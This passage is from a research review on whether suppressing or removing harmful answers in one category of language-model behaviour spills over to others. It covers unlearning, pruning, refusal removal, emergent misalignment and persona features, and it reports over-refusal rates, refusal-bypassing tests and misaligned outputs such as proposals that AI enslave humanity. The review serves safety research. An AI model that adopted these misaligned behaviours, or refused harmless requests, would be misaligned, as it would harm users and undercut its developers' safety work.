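- RMU pushes the activations that harmful answers produce towards a random vector.
- Circuit Breaker makes those activations perpendicular to the ones in the original model.
- Safe Unlearning lowers the probability of the harmful answer and also trains on the refusals.

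For a harmful answer $y$ to a request $x$, Safe Unlearning minimises

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(-\beta\,\log\frac{P(y\mid x)}{P_0(y\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $P$ is the probability under the model in training, $P_0$ is the probability under the original model, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. Training pushes the answer's log-probability down with a force proportional to $\sigma(\beta\log(P/P_0))$. This factor starts at 0.5 and fades towards 0 as the answer becomes less likely than it was originally. Halving $\beta$ means the log ratio must fall twice as far before the force drops by the same proportion. DPO contains a similar term, and the gentle and strong versions differ only in $\beta$, which is smaller in the strong one.

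The team then asked the questions using five methods of bypassing refusal and counted the harmful answers with a classifier. The table shows the average across the five methods. Its over-refusal columns show the share of 250 harmless but harmful-sounding XSTest questions that each model refused.

| Training | Llama: trained questions | Llama: unseen questions | Llama: over-refusal | Mistral: trained questions | Mistral: unseen questions | Mistral: over-refusal |
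|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain set only | 73% | 80% | 4.0% | 84% | 84% | 2.8% |
| Refusal training | 73% | 71% | 4.4% | 66% | 68% | 5.6% |
| DPO, gentle | 27% | 32% | 8.8% | 16% | 19% | 17.6% |
| DPO, strong | 2% | 3% | 35.6% | 4% | 5% | 24.4% |
| RMU | 3% | 6% | 11.6% | 17% | 22% | 2.0% |
| Circuit Breaker | 3% | 4% | 5.2% | 6% | 7% | 10.0% |
| Safe Unlearning | 4% | 4% | 29.6% | 4% | 7% | 7.2% |

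On unseen questions, refusal training only lowered the rate of harmful answers from 80% to 71% in Llama and from 84% to 68% in Mistral. Strong DPO, Circuit Breaker and Safe Unlearning all brought it below 10%. Larger models showed the same contrast. In Qwen 2.5 32B, Safe Unlearning cut the average rate across three ways of bypassing refusal from 62% to under 1%, while refusal training only cut it to 59%.

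Refusal training transferred to new questions fairly well, although these figures seem to show that only unlearning did. The figures come from tests that bypassed refusal, which was easy to do, and refusal training did just as badly in them on the questions it had trained on. When the team asked the questions directly, refusal training cut Mistral's harmful answers from 63% to 25% on trained questions and from 67% to 34% on unseen ones.

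Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to what each method trains on. Attempts to bypass refusal usually reword the request or surround it with other text, which greatly changes the model's representation of the request. The harmful answer changes little, so a method that suppresses the answer still works.

Part of the result also follows from their definition of unlearning. They count a method as unlearning if it greatly lowers the probability of harmful answers, which is why strong DPO qualifies. Such methods should therefore produce fewer harmful answers to the trained questions. The more informative finding is that the reduction was nearly as large on the other 100 questions.

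### Unseen questions from familiar categories

A random split of one benchmark puts almost every kind of harm in both halves. If a category contains ten of the 200 questions, the chance that all ten end up in the test half is less than one in a thousand. For example, the training questions included one about buying a handgun illegally, and the test questions included one about hiring a hitman. The experiment didn't train any model on theft alone, so the result doesn't show that suppressing theft also suppresses bomb-making.

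Every unseen question was probably closely related to something in training. Overlap between related concepts could therefore explain the whole effect, even if there is no component that all harms share.

Changes in the probabilities of individual words give some evidence of a broader effect. In an answer about hiring a hitman, the probability of the word "criminal" fell from 0.51 to 0.00004 after Safe Unlearning. The probability that Llama would open an answer to another unseen harmful request with "Here" fell from 0.23 to almost zero, but for a question about business etiquette in Japan it barely changed, from 0.934 to 0.928. The model seems to have learned to avoid this opening only when the request is harmful, since simply suppressing stock phrases should have lowered both probabilities. The retain set could also explain the contrast, because it contains many ordinary answers that probably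 begin the same way.

Zhang and colleagues also report perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text and equals 1 if the model predicts every token with certainty. For harmful answers to unseen questions, Llama's perplexity rose from 1.7 to 589,000 after Safe Unlearning. Picking tokens uniformly at random from Llama's vocabulary would give only about 128,000. A model that merely lacked knowledge of bombs would still predict ordinary words such as "the" quite well, so a value this high suggests that Safe Unlearning trained the model to give harmful answers very low probability rather than removing the knowledge needed to predict them.

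They came closer to testing new categories with AIR-Bench 2024, a benchmark with 16 risk categories drawn from regulations and policy documents. After Safe Unlearning, they asked Llama 15 questions from each category, with refusal bypassed, and described failures in at least seven. In discrimination, child harm and hate, most failures involved harms that the request didn't state openly, such as sorting people's profiles by nationality. In privacy, sexual content, violence and extremism, and operational misuse, the failures often depended on context or policy. For instance, a chemical sprayer can be harmless or dangerous depending on who builds it. With only 15 questions per category, the rates are imprecise. Five harmful answers would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%.

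The failures have two plausible explanations. Spillover may depend on shared steps and phrases, and biased answers don't share these with instructions for a crime. Or it may depend on a general harm signal that these requests are too subtle to trigger. Some failures on HarmBench itself fit the first explanation better. The trained models still wrote persuasive articles on plainly harmful theses, such as that people with disabilities are a burden on the economy. Zhang and colleagues say this is because there are many different ways to argue such a case, whereas most instructions for building a bomb share the same few steps.

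### The cost to harmless questions

After Safe Unlearning, Llama declined 74 of the 250 harmless XSTest questions (29.6%), up from 10 before. Some of its apparent safety on unseen harms may therefore come from refusing anything that sounds dangerous. But over-refusal can't account for all the spillover, because Llama trained with Circuit Breaker suppressed unseen harms equally well and declined only 5.2% of the harmless questions. However, the models trained with Circuit Breaker often answered harmful requests with nonsense, and a count of refusals could miss it if they answered harmless questions the same way.

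The models did much better on questions that were close in subject to the training questions but didn't sound harmful. The team wrote 100 of these with GPT-4o's help, including one about how cash machines work, to match a training question about card skimming, and one about legal uses of a VPN. After Safe Unlearning, Llama still gave useful answers to 97% of them and Mistral to 99%. Together with the over-refusal on XSTest, this suggests that the damage spread by how harmful a question sounds, since damage that spread by subject should have affected these questions most. That fits a change to a general harm signal, or to refusal itself, better than it fits overlap between particular subjects.

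General degradation looks unlikely in these models. Llama scored 67.8% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, with only the retain set and 67.4% after Safe Unlearning. But the retain set was essential to preserving other abilities. Without it, Llama's conversation quality score fell from 6.78 to 3.23 out of 10. Most of that damage didn't show up on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, where Llama's score fell only to 66.3%.

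### Finding the weights behind harmful answers

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, suppress harmful answers in one category by pruning the model (setting selected weights to zero), then measure the effect on other categories. They present pruning as a way to study the model, not as a safety measure ready for use.

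To choose the weights, they run the model on harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the model is likely to give the harmful answer. For a weight $W$, they compute

$$I = W\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W}$$

Setting the weight to zero changes it by $-W$, so the loss changes by approximately $-I$. For example, if a weight is 0.2 and its gradient is −3, then $I$ is −0.6, and removing the weight raises the loss by about 0.6. Weights with negative scores therefore help to produce the harmful answer. Orgad and colleagues keep the sign, which many pruning methods ignore, because weights with positive scores make the harmful answer less likely, and pruning those with large positive scores makes a model more harmful.

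Some of the weights with strongly negative scores also matter for ordinary tasks, such as writing grammatical sentences. The team finds these by scoring the weights on 412 harmless instructions, this time ignoring the sign, since a large effect in either direction could matter. They then prune

$$S(p,q) = S^{s}(q) - S^{u}(p)$$

where $S^{s}(q)$ is the top fraction $q$ of weights for harmful answers, $S^{u}(p)$ is the top fraction $p$ for harmless ones, and the minus sign removes every weight that appears in both sets. What remains is about 0.0005% of the model, or roughly 40,000 weights out of eight billion.

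This subtraction may make spillover more likely. The weights a model uses specifically for malware probably also help with ordinary programming, so programming tasks among the harmless instructions would keep those weights from being pruned. The weights left to prune would then tend to be those that different harms share. Pruning can therefore show that shared weights exist, but not that the model has no weights specific to each harm.

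### Pruning one harm and testing another

The main experiment covered five categories: malware, hate speech, physical harm, privacy violation and adult content. To test spillover from malware to privacy, Orgad and colleagues selected weights using malware prompts, leaving out prompts that also involved privacy, such as a request for malware that steals personal data. They then tested the models only on privacy. They repeated this for the other pairs of categories in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Qwen 2.5 32B.

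Pruning for any one category substantially reduced harmful answers in all the others. For instance, pruning for malware reduced hate speech, instructions for physical harm and adult content. Malware and hate speech differ in both subject and the typical layout of an answer, so this is the most direct evidence so far of spillover between distant harms. In image generators, by contrast, erasing "weapons" did not remove any pictures of fights.

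The team also compared the weights they had selected for each category, using the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in either. Pairs of harmful categories consistently overlapped more than any harmful category did with general-knowledge questions, where the overlap was close to zero. This is weaker evidence than the pruning result, because some of the overlap between harms could reflect the form of the answers. Many harmful answers are long and instructional, whereas answers to general-knowledge questions are short and factual. The overlap between two unrelated harmless subjects, both with long answers, would be a better baseline.

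The team ran two controls to test whether pruning any weights would have had the same effect. In the first, they pruned random weights, matching their number and size to the original selection within each weight matrix. This changed neither harmful answers nor general ability. In the second, they spared the top-ranked weights and pruned the next group. Harmful answers fell, but by less than with the original selection, and the difference was larger in the two Qwen models. The effect therefore depends on which weights are removed, although the ranking has no sharp boundary.

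Another comparison makes general degradation a less likely explanation for the drop in harmful answers. When the team pruned weights selected for factual knowledge, factual accuracy and harmful answers declined together. Pruning weights selected for harmful answers sharply reduced those answers with much less loss of accuracy. It still lowered Llama's accuracy on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge benchmark, from 68% to 64%, and its average on several reasoning tests from 63% to 58%.

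Pruning also suppressed harmful answers less completely on a different benchmark, even when the pruning data covered a mixture of harms. On held-out prompts from the benchmark that supplied the pruning data, the best setting cut Llama's harmfulness score by 97% with refusal bypassed, while lowering its TriviaQA score by at most 10 percentage points. The harmfulness score runs from 0 for a harmless answer to 1 for a fully harmful one. On the 150 prompts from the five test categories, the chosen setting reduced Llama's score only from about 0.67 to 0.35, and Qwen 32B still scored 0.46 after pruning. Some of the gap arises because the 97% figure is the best result from a search over settings, but part of it probably reflects incomplete transfer to new prompts.

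One method of bypassing refusal cancelled the benefit of pruning in Llama at some strengths. At one such strength, the pruned model scored 0.245 and the original 0.218.

### How safety training changes the result

The shared weights seem to result partly from safety training. Orgad and colleagues pruned models at different stages of training and looked for how far they could reduce harmfulness without lowering TriviaQA accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. They bypassed refusal in two ways, and the stronger method also removed weights responsible for refusing.

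| Model | Reduction with refusal bypassed | Reduction with refusal bypassed more strongly |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, after initial pretraining | 47% | Not tested |
| OLMo 3 7B, after training on example answers | 82% | 39% |
| OLMo 3 7B, after DPO | 98% | 94% |
| OLMo 3 7B, after reinforcement learning | 99% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained | 57% | Not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B, safety-trained | 95% | 97% |
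| Mistral 7B, trained to follow instructions only | 90% | 40% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, pretrained | 97% | Not tested |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, safety-trained | 96% | 97% |

In OLMo, the effect developed in two steps. After training on example answers, pruning worked well only while the model could still refuse. Refusals rose from 46% to 96% of harmful requests, which accounted for most of the drop in harmful answers. After DPO, pruning also worked when the team removed the model's ability to refuse, so by then the model produced harmful answers partly through weights that it needed much less for other tasks.

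Qwen is an exception, because its pretrained version responded to pruning as well as its safety-trained version did. Before pruning, the pretrained version refused 48% of harmful requests even with refusal bypassed, and Orgad and colleagues suggest that its pretraining data contained examples of safe behaviour. OLMo's training stages differ in data as well as method, so comparing them can't show that DPO itself caused the change. The team says this would need a more controlled experiment.

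The results also depended on model size. In a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, the researchers couldn't separate harmful answers from general ability at all. They could in the 7-billion version, but with a considerable trade-off, and the separation was best at 14 and 32 billion. If the trend continues, an intervention on one harm would be more likely to affect others in larger models.

These results also help test whether the shared component is refusal. Orgad and colleagues selected separate sets of weights for producing harmful answers, refusing, detecting harm and explaining it, and no two sets had a Jaccard similarity above 0.033. The sets for refusal and harmful answers also differed in location. Pruning the refusal weights in five to seven consecutive layers had the same effect as pruning them everywhere. Pruning the harmful-answer weights in any one quarter of the layers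 did not match full pruning in any of the three models, and pruning them in half the layers did so only in Llama. The weights that produce harmful answers are few but spread through much of the network, so a search for a single layer or direction could easily miss most of them.

### Spillover onto harmless requests

The pruned models did well on standard benchmarks, but Orgad and colleagues suspected that these tests would miss damage on topics close to the suppressed ones. They wrote harmless questions about personal finance, where models learn to refuse some requests, such as those about insider trading.

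| Model | Declined before | Declined after | Opened with an apology before | Opened with an apology after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.3% | 70.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0% | 1.4% | 0% | 73.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 45.9% |

Llama went from answering most of the questions to declining most of them. The two Qwen models usually apologised and then answered. A keyword detector that counts every apology as a refusal would give all three models similar refusal rates, although only Llama had become much less useful.

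Pruning also affected some harmless tasks, such as explaining why a request is harmful. Qwen 14B declined to do this 1% of the time before pruning and 99% of the time after. With refusal bypassed, the pruned model could still explain the harm, though its explanations scored 3.9 out of 5, compared with 5.0 before pruning. Llama became worse at recognising harmless requests, wrongly labelling 32% of them harmful, up from 2%. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models can lose the ability to produce harmful content while keeping the ability to understand it. That holds fairly well with refusal bypassed, but someone using the pruned models normally would see much less of that understanding.

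None of the four explanations fits the whole pattern. A shared harm component would explain why distant harms changed and distant harmless subjects mostly didn't, but not why the answers to harmless finance questions changed. Pruning may have made it harder for the model to produce harmful answers and also made the model more likely to refuse anything near a subject it had learned to refuse. That would explain both the finance results and the increase in refusals.

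### Bad advice as a separate kind of harm

Orgad and colleagues also tested whether shared weights explain emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. For example, a model trained to give bad medical advice might suggest stealing from a spouse when someone asks about a troubled marriage.

The team used three sets of 6,000 examples: bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. For each set, they trained a model on 5,000 of the examples and had it answer the questions from the remaining 1,000. They used these answers to select weights, pruned those weights from the original model, and then trained the pruned model on the same 5,000 examples. A judge model scored its answers to eight open-ended questions. An answer counted as emergent misalignment only if it was badly misaligned,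 coherent and outside the subject of the training. The last condition kept risky financial advice from counting as spillover when the model had been trained to give it.

Pruning the selected weights substantially reduced emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour beyond the subject of the training, but pruning random weights did not. In most cases, pruning weights selected from one subject worked about as well when the model was trained on another. The pruned models still learned the bad advice they were trained on as thoroughly as the unpruned ones.

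However, when the team pruned the weights for harmful answers, emergent misalignment fell only occasionally, and by much less. If one component controlled everything harmful, pruning either set of weights should have reduced emergent misalignment. The model seems to have at least two shared mechanisms, one for complying with harmful requests and another for giving bad advice to people who asked for nothing harmful. If a developer suppressed a model's answers to malware requests, the model could therefore produce less hate speech but still give dangerous medical advice.

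### Where transfer is weak or harmful

Training on many harms still leaves gaps in the categories with the fewest examples. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) applied DPO to three models with their built-in safeguards removed. They used a language model to sort all the prompts into harm categories. The categories that each supplied less than 5% of the training prompts together made up 14% of the training set but 39% of the test set.

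After standard DPO, the models gave harmful answers to 29.7% of test prompts in these rare categories, compared with 16.5% in the common ones. Before training, they had given harmful answers to 73% to 94% of prompts, depending on the model and benchmark. The rare categories probably improved a great deal, either through spillover or through the few examples they did have. But if a shared component accounted for all of this improvement, the number of examples in each category should hardly matter. Some of the gap could also come from the prompts, since harmful answers in the rare categories may have been harder to suppress from the start.

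Kumar and colleagues then reordered the training examples without adding any. They ranked the examples by whether the model's own answer was more like the safe answer or the unsafe one, and trained from easy to hard in three stages. The harmful-answer rate fell to 7.5% in the rare categories and 4.4% in the common ones. For malware and cyberattacks, which made up 2.1% of the training prompts, it fell from 24.2% to 3.8%. The drop in percentage points was larger for the rare categories, but the rates in both groups fell by about three-quarters. Harmful answers were still about 1.7 times as common in the rare categories, so the new order seems to have strengthened suppression everywhere rather than closing the gap.

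Over-refusal on XSTest stayed at or near zero throughout, unlike in Llama after Safe Unlearning, so broad suppression of harmful answers doesn't always come with refusals of harmless questions.

Training against one kind of failure can also make another worse. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained models to respond to a manipulative prompt as they would to a plain version of it. One method matches the model's written outputs across the two prompts, and three match its internal activations or attention patterns. The experiments cover types of failure rather than categories of harmful content, so they test the idea of a shared component only indirectly.

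Suppressing one failure sometimes reduced another. Matching outputs on prompts designed to bypass refusal also reduced sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Training against sycophancy with one of the internal methods made refusal harder to bypass. Transfer was also strong within a single type of failure. One model would adopt the identity of a historical figure after reading facts about that person. Matching outputs using only facts about Hitler stopped it from adopting any of 43 other identities. One internal method did the same, but it also made the model's answers worse when the identity was benign.

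The negative transfer came from training Gemma 3 27B against frustration, meaning the distressed replies it gives when a user repeatedly rejects its answers. Matching outputs nearly eliminated these replies. All three internal methods made them more frequent, and this training also weakened the model's refusals of harmful requests.

Gautam and colleagues found that the three internal methods act through the same linear pathway in the model, while matching outputs changes a different direction. Suppressing one behaviour through a shared pathway can therefore improve or worsen another, so knowing that two behaviours share part of a model is not enough to predict the effect.

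## Removing refusals in one category and testing the others

If different harms share a refusal mechanism, training a model to stop refusing one of them should weaken its refusals of the others. This is the reverse of suppression, but its effects are easier to see when a model already refuses nearly every request, because suppression can raise the refusal rate only slightly, while removing refusals can lower it much further. For example, subtracting 2 from the log-odds of refusal lowers a 95% rate to 72%.

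### Two target categories and seven tests

In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) removed refusals from two open chat models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They targeted either cybersecurity or physical safety (labelled "safety"). For each target, they collected the model's own refusals and trained the model to make them less likely, without showing it any harmful answers.

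They then tested seven categories, using a judge model to classify each reply as a refusal or not. For bias and toxicity, the judge instead checked for biased or toxic replies, so the table gives the percentage that were neither. The last row covers harmless questions from XSTest, where a lower figure is better.

| Refused, or free of bias or toxicity (%) | Mistral: before | Mistral: cybersecurity removed | Mistral: safety removed | Qwen: before | Qwen: cybersecurity removed | Qwen: safety removed |
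|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67 | 6 | 10 | 93 | 10 | 13 |
| Safety | 94 | 64 | 36.6 | 98 | 91 | 18.3 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 94.5 | 39.5 | 100 | 94.5 | 62 |
| Toxicity | 100 | 99 | 96.5 | 100 | 100 | 71 |
| Sensitive content | 22.8 | 23.7 | 16.7 | 35 | 24.6 | 7 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 39.6 | 16.7 | 41.7 | 41.7 | 33.3 |
| Privacy | 28 | 28 | 9.5 | 32 | 32 | 25 |
| Harmless questions | 42 | 44.5 | 34.5 | 51.5 | 47 | 10.5 |

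In Mistral, removing cybersecurity refusals cut safety refusals from 94% to 64%. The bias score fell from 96.5% to 94.5%, which could be chance on 200 questions. Removing safety refusals had a much wider effect. It cut cybersecurity refusals from 67% to 10% and the bias score from 96.5% to 39.5%. In log-odds, the bias score fell by 3.7, more than safety refusals, which fell by 3.3.

Qwen shows a similar contrast, although its two targets were trained with different methods. Training only a small set of added weights removed its cybersecurity refusals but wasn't enough for the safety target. When asked whether to put a fork in a wall socket, the model produced a web server's "Forbidden" error page instead of its usual warning. The training had suppressed the wording of the refusal without making the model comply. Mushtaq and colleagues then trained all of Qwen's weights for the safety target,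 so the wider spillover could come partly from the stronger method. Mistral is the fairer comparison because they used the lighter method for both targets.

Mistral's toxicity score fell only from 100% to 96.5% after the safety training, but this may not mean that toxicity refusals have a separate mechanism. A model with a true refusal rate of 99.8% would often score 100% on 200 questions, and a fall from 99.8% to 96.5% is 2.9 in log-odds, nearly as large as the fall for safety. Qwen's toxicity score fell substantially, to 71%. The scores for privacy and sensitive content had little room to fall, because both models refused few of those requests to begin with.

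General knowledge barely changed. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, Mistral lost 0.3 points after the cybersecurity training and 1.1 after the safety training, and Qwen lost 0.2 each time. The team had chosen versions whose MMLU scores had fallen by less than 3%, which partly explains the small losses. The results still show that refusals can disappear across several categories without a large loss of knowledge. Other abilities may still have been damaged, since in *From Theft to Bomb-Making* a model's conversation score halved while its MMLU score hardly moved.

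The harmless questions help to distinguish the two interventions. After the safety training, Qwen refused 10.5% of them, down from 51.5%, which is consistent with it becoming less ready to refuse anything that sounds dangerous. The cybersecurity training changed these refusals by less than five percentage points in either model. However, the starting rates are suspiciously high. *From Theft to Bomb-Making* recorded a refusal rate of only 2.8% for a Mistral 7B model on harmless XSTest questions, so the two studies may have chosen questions or counted refusals differently.

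Mushtaq and colleagues also trained the models on harmful answers in the target category, which is the more usual way to remove refusals. Spillover followed much the same pattern. After this training in the safety category, for example, Mistral's cybersecurity refusals fell to 17% and its bias score to 45%. Spillover therefore does not require learning to produce harmful text.

### What a retain set can restore

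The team next repeated the safety training with a retain set of ordinary harmless instructions and refusals from the other categories. In Mistral, cybersecurity refusals recovered to 69.5%, slightly above their original level, while safety refusals stayed low at 40.9%. The bias score recovered only to 56.5%. In Qwen, cybersecurity refusals reached 55%, well below the original 93%, and the bias score reached 70%.

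Mistral's cybersecurity result is hard to explain if one fixed threshold controls every refusal, because restoring refusals in one category should then have restored them in the other. The model must be able to treat the two categories differently, even if training on safety alone changes both. But the retain set contained examples from the categories that the team tested, so the experiment can't show whether refusals would also recover in a category left out of the set.

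### Does similarity explain the spread?

Mushtaq and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' activations from before the intervention. They recorded the layer 5 activations at the last token of 200 prompts from each category. After subtracting an average, they took the direction in which each category's activations varied most as its concept vector. They then compared the cybersecurity and safety vectors with the activations for prompts in other categories.

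In Mistral, the cybersecurity vector was more similar to safety prompts than to the rest, while the safety vector was similar to prompts from every category. This matches the pattern of lost refusals, but the evidence comes from only two vectors at one layer. The team chose that layer because an earlier study had linked early layers to refusal. They report no comparison with random directions or harmless topics. These comparisons matter because the measurements of refusal directions showed that chance alone can produce cosines above 0.4 at the end of a prompt.

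The vectors may also fail to capture what distinguishes safety prompts from other prompts. If the average subtracted from the safety prompts was their own, the direction of greatest variation describes how safety prompts differ from each other, perhaps in length or phrasing.

Another problem is that the safety category is broad, covering any prompt about physical safety, from making a nail bomb to stepping in front of a truck. Sensitive content includes violence, and medical questions often concern injuries, so these categories overlap with safety by definition. Training on such a broad category could affect many others simply because it includes similar requests, and its vector would resemble theirs for the same reason. That explanation works less well for bias, where the questions ask the model to choose between people of different religions, although one sample question asks who planted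 a bomb.

A causal test would change the overlap and keep everything else the same. Researchers could identify the component that cybersecurity and safety prompts share, block training from changing it, and train until cybersecurity refusals had fallen as far as before. If the model still refused safety prompts, the shared component would be a likely cause of the spillover. Blocking a random component of the same size would show whether any restriction on training has this effect. The categories should be equally broad. Researchers should also compare them after refusals in the targeted category have fallen by the same amount, because Qwen's outputs in untargeted categories drifted further from the original the longer its safety training continued.

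*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) did include a random baseline in a related experiment. The researchers first measured how much of each unrelated test prompt's activation lay in the space that the training prompts occupied. They then trained versions of Qwen 2.5 32B on risky financial advice or insecure code. At the last token in layer 32, this overlap explained 73–84% of the variation in how closely the test prompts' activations moved with those of the training prompts. Overlap with random directions explained only 3–5%. In the final layer, the real overlap explained 26–30%.

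This is better evidence that existing overlap influences how a change spreads, although it measures changes inside the model rather than harmful answers. The team also used activations from before the training to predict how harmful each answer would be afterwards, and the predictions explained 20–50% of the variation. Neither result comes from changing the overlap itself.

### A change of topic or a change of character

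Spillover can also occur between topics whose representations have little in common. Training on one topic may teach a model a general policy, such as complying with whatever a user asks. It may also strengthen a persona, a character with consistent traits that the model learned from its training text. For example, a model that learns to write like a villain on one subject may do so on others too.

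Spillover could depend on the topic of the training examples or on the character they imply, and these two explanations lead to different predictions. Suppose two training sets contain the same flawed computer code, but in one set the user has asked for the flaws to teach a class. If spillover depends on the topic, both sets should have similar effects. If it depends on the implied character, only the set without the innocent explanation should make the model malicious.

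Experiments on emergent misalignment come close to this comparison. Betley and colleagues described the effect in 2025, after training GPT-4o to write insecure code that users had not requested. Nature Asia's Japanese summary (2026) of their later article reports that the trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model. Some answers proposed that AI should enslave humanity. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear when Betley and colleagues trained models on secure code, or on insecure code with an educational purpose. The result for educational code is strong evidence that topic alone does not explain the effect.

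In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such a character inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and selected 1,000 that became more active on test questions after the model was trained on bad advice. They then added each feature to the original model's activations to see which caused misalignment. The feature with the strongest effect was active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it from misaligned versions made them give fewer.

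Their explanation is that a model learns many characters from text before anyone trains it as an assistant. Training on a narrow set of bad answers strengthens a malicious character because this makes those answers more likely, and the model also takes on the character's other behaviour. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Adding a single feature could raise the rate of misaligned answers to 62%. They searched a million web documents for the text most related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

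A persona differs from an absence of refusals. Wang and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI never trained to refuse harmful requests. It scored 7% for misalignment, with all the misaligned answers in a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. After training on bad advice about one subject, it became broadly misaligned, much as the safety-trained version did. Pruning experiments support this distinction, because removing the weights behind harmful answers only occasionally reduced emergent misalignment.

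A general policy of complying explains most of what Mushtaq and colleagues call emergent misalignment, without a malicious persona. Their tests mainly measure whether a model grants a harmful request, not whether it volunteers harm. Even the biased answers came from questions that invited them. For instance, when asked after the safety training which of two friends was a religious extremist, Qwen named the Muslim friend. Researchers could look for a malicious persona by asking the same models for ordinary advice about health or money and checking whether the answers had become harmful.

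### Evidence against a single persona

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that how harmfully a trained model answers a question depends a good deal on the question's subject. The subject should matter little if training simply switched the model to an evil character. The researchers took 822 real chatbot prompts that a model could answer in a harmful way and measured how far each prompt's activation lay from the average for the training prompts. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the trained model's answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of models and training sets, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before training.

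That correlation is probably higher than it would be for individual prompts, because the team averaged harmfulness over groups of up to 20 and reported the best layer. But the pattern held across many layers. Models that the team only instructed to be evil showed no consistent pattern, with correlations from −0.66 to 0.69. Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is generalisation from particular data rather than a complete change of persona.

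Their measure of distance includes how material is presented as well as its subject. Training sets that presented bad material as advice caused about twice as much misalignment as sets that presented the same material as code, probably because most test questions also ask for advice. A similar effect could plausibly cause spillover between harms that have nothing in common except how users ask about them.

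Li and colleagues also found that the direction for misalignment depends on the training data. In an OLMo model, the directions from bad medical advice and risky financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code averaged −0.04. Removing the medical direction from the model trained on medical advice cut its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised them to 15.3%. A developer who removed a "misalignment direction" found with one kind of training data could therefore make misalignment from another kind worse. By contrast, *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* reports that training on different narrow tasks changed the weights in similar ways. The OLMo results suggest that this similarity may depend on how alike the formats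 of the training sets are.

Both accounts could be partly right. Training may strengthen a general character whose influence is greatest on prompts like the training examples. That would explain why the purpose of insecure code matters and why the effect weakens on prompts less like those examples. There could also be several such characters. Besides the toxic persona, Wang and colleagues found features for sarcasm and bad-advice satire that produced different kinds of misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight behaviours in eight models after training on 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could behave very differently.

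Some misalignment also appears without malicious training data. Yoon and colleagues trained a model on unusual but harmless preferences. After training on aesthetic tastes, 5.9% of its coherent answers were misaligned, and after training on scatological tastes, 4.5% were. Both rates are at least as high as the 4.0% found in an earlier experiment with insecure code. Misalignment at these low rates may come from a general disturbance of the model's safety training rather than from a villainous character. Experiments on larger effects need a harmless training set of this kind for comparison.

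How easily training reverses the effect is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues found that 35 short training steps on secure code reduced misaligned answers in their insecure-code model to 0.1%, and the same number on correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%. If a general persona caused the misalignment, training on an unrelated subject would be expected to reverse it. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similarly quick recovery that depended largely on differences in response length. After the researchers corrected for length, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

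### Behaviours that training documents link together

Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, created links between behaviours instead of searching for existing ones. They wrote 1,000 documents about a fictional character with two unrelated traits and mixed them with ordinary web text. One such character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. They trained a model on this mix, then on question-and-answer pairs that showed only the first trait.

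A model that had learned to talk like a rubber duck also showed the second trait and began urging users to let friendships fade. Across three characters and two models, the untargeted behaviour appeared in 23–93% of answers to questions designed to reveal it. It never appeared after training on only the documents or only the question-and-answer pairs. Ordinary tests before the final training would not have detected the connection.

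In Qwen 3.5 9B, the untargeted behaviour appeared in 49–93% of answers after training on its partner, but in only 0–10% after training on a similar alternative, such as an interest in chemistry instead of quantum mechanics. Further training in general was therefore not the cause. For one character, though, the instructions for writing the documents stated that anyone who prefers an animal other than owls also prefers a tree other than acacias, so the model may have learned some of this selectivity directly from the documents.

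Hahm and colleagues then tested whether overlapping directions caused the link. They computed a direction for the targeted behaviour and added it to the activations of the model that had read the documents. This also produced the untargeted behaviour, at rates of up to 60%, 90% and 70% for the three characters. When they removed the untargeted behaviour's direction from this one before adding it, the rates still reached 70%, 80% and 60%. Linear overlap at the layer where they intervened therefore can't fully explain the link.

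The percentages are rough, since they come from ten questions per behaviour at the most effective layer and strength for each character. Later layers could also recreate an overlap that the researchers had removed earlier, as happened with some harm directions. Still, this comes closer to a causal test than the comparison of concept vectors. It shows that two behaviours can affect each other even when their directions don't overlap where the researchers intervene.

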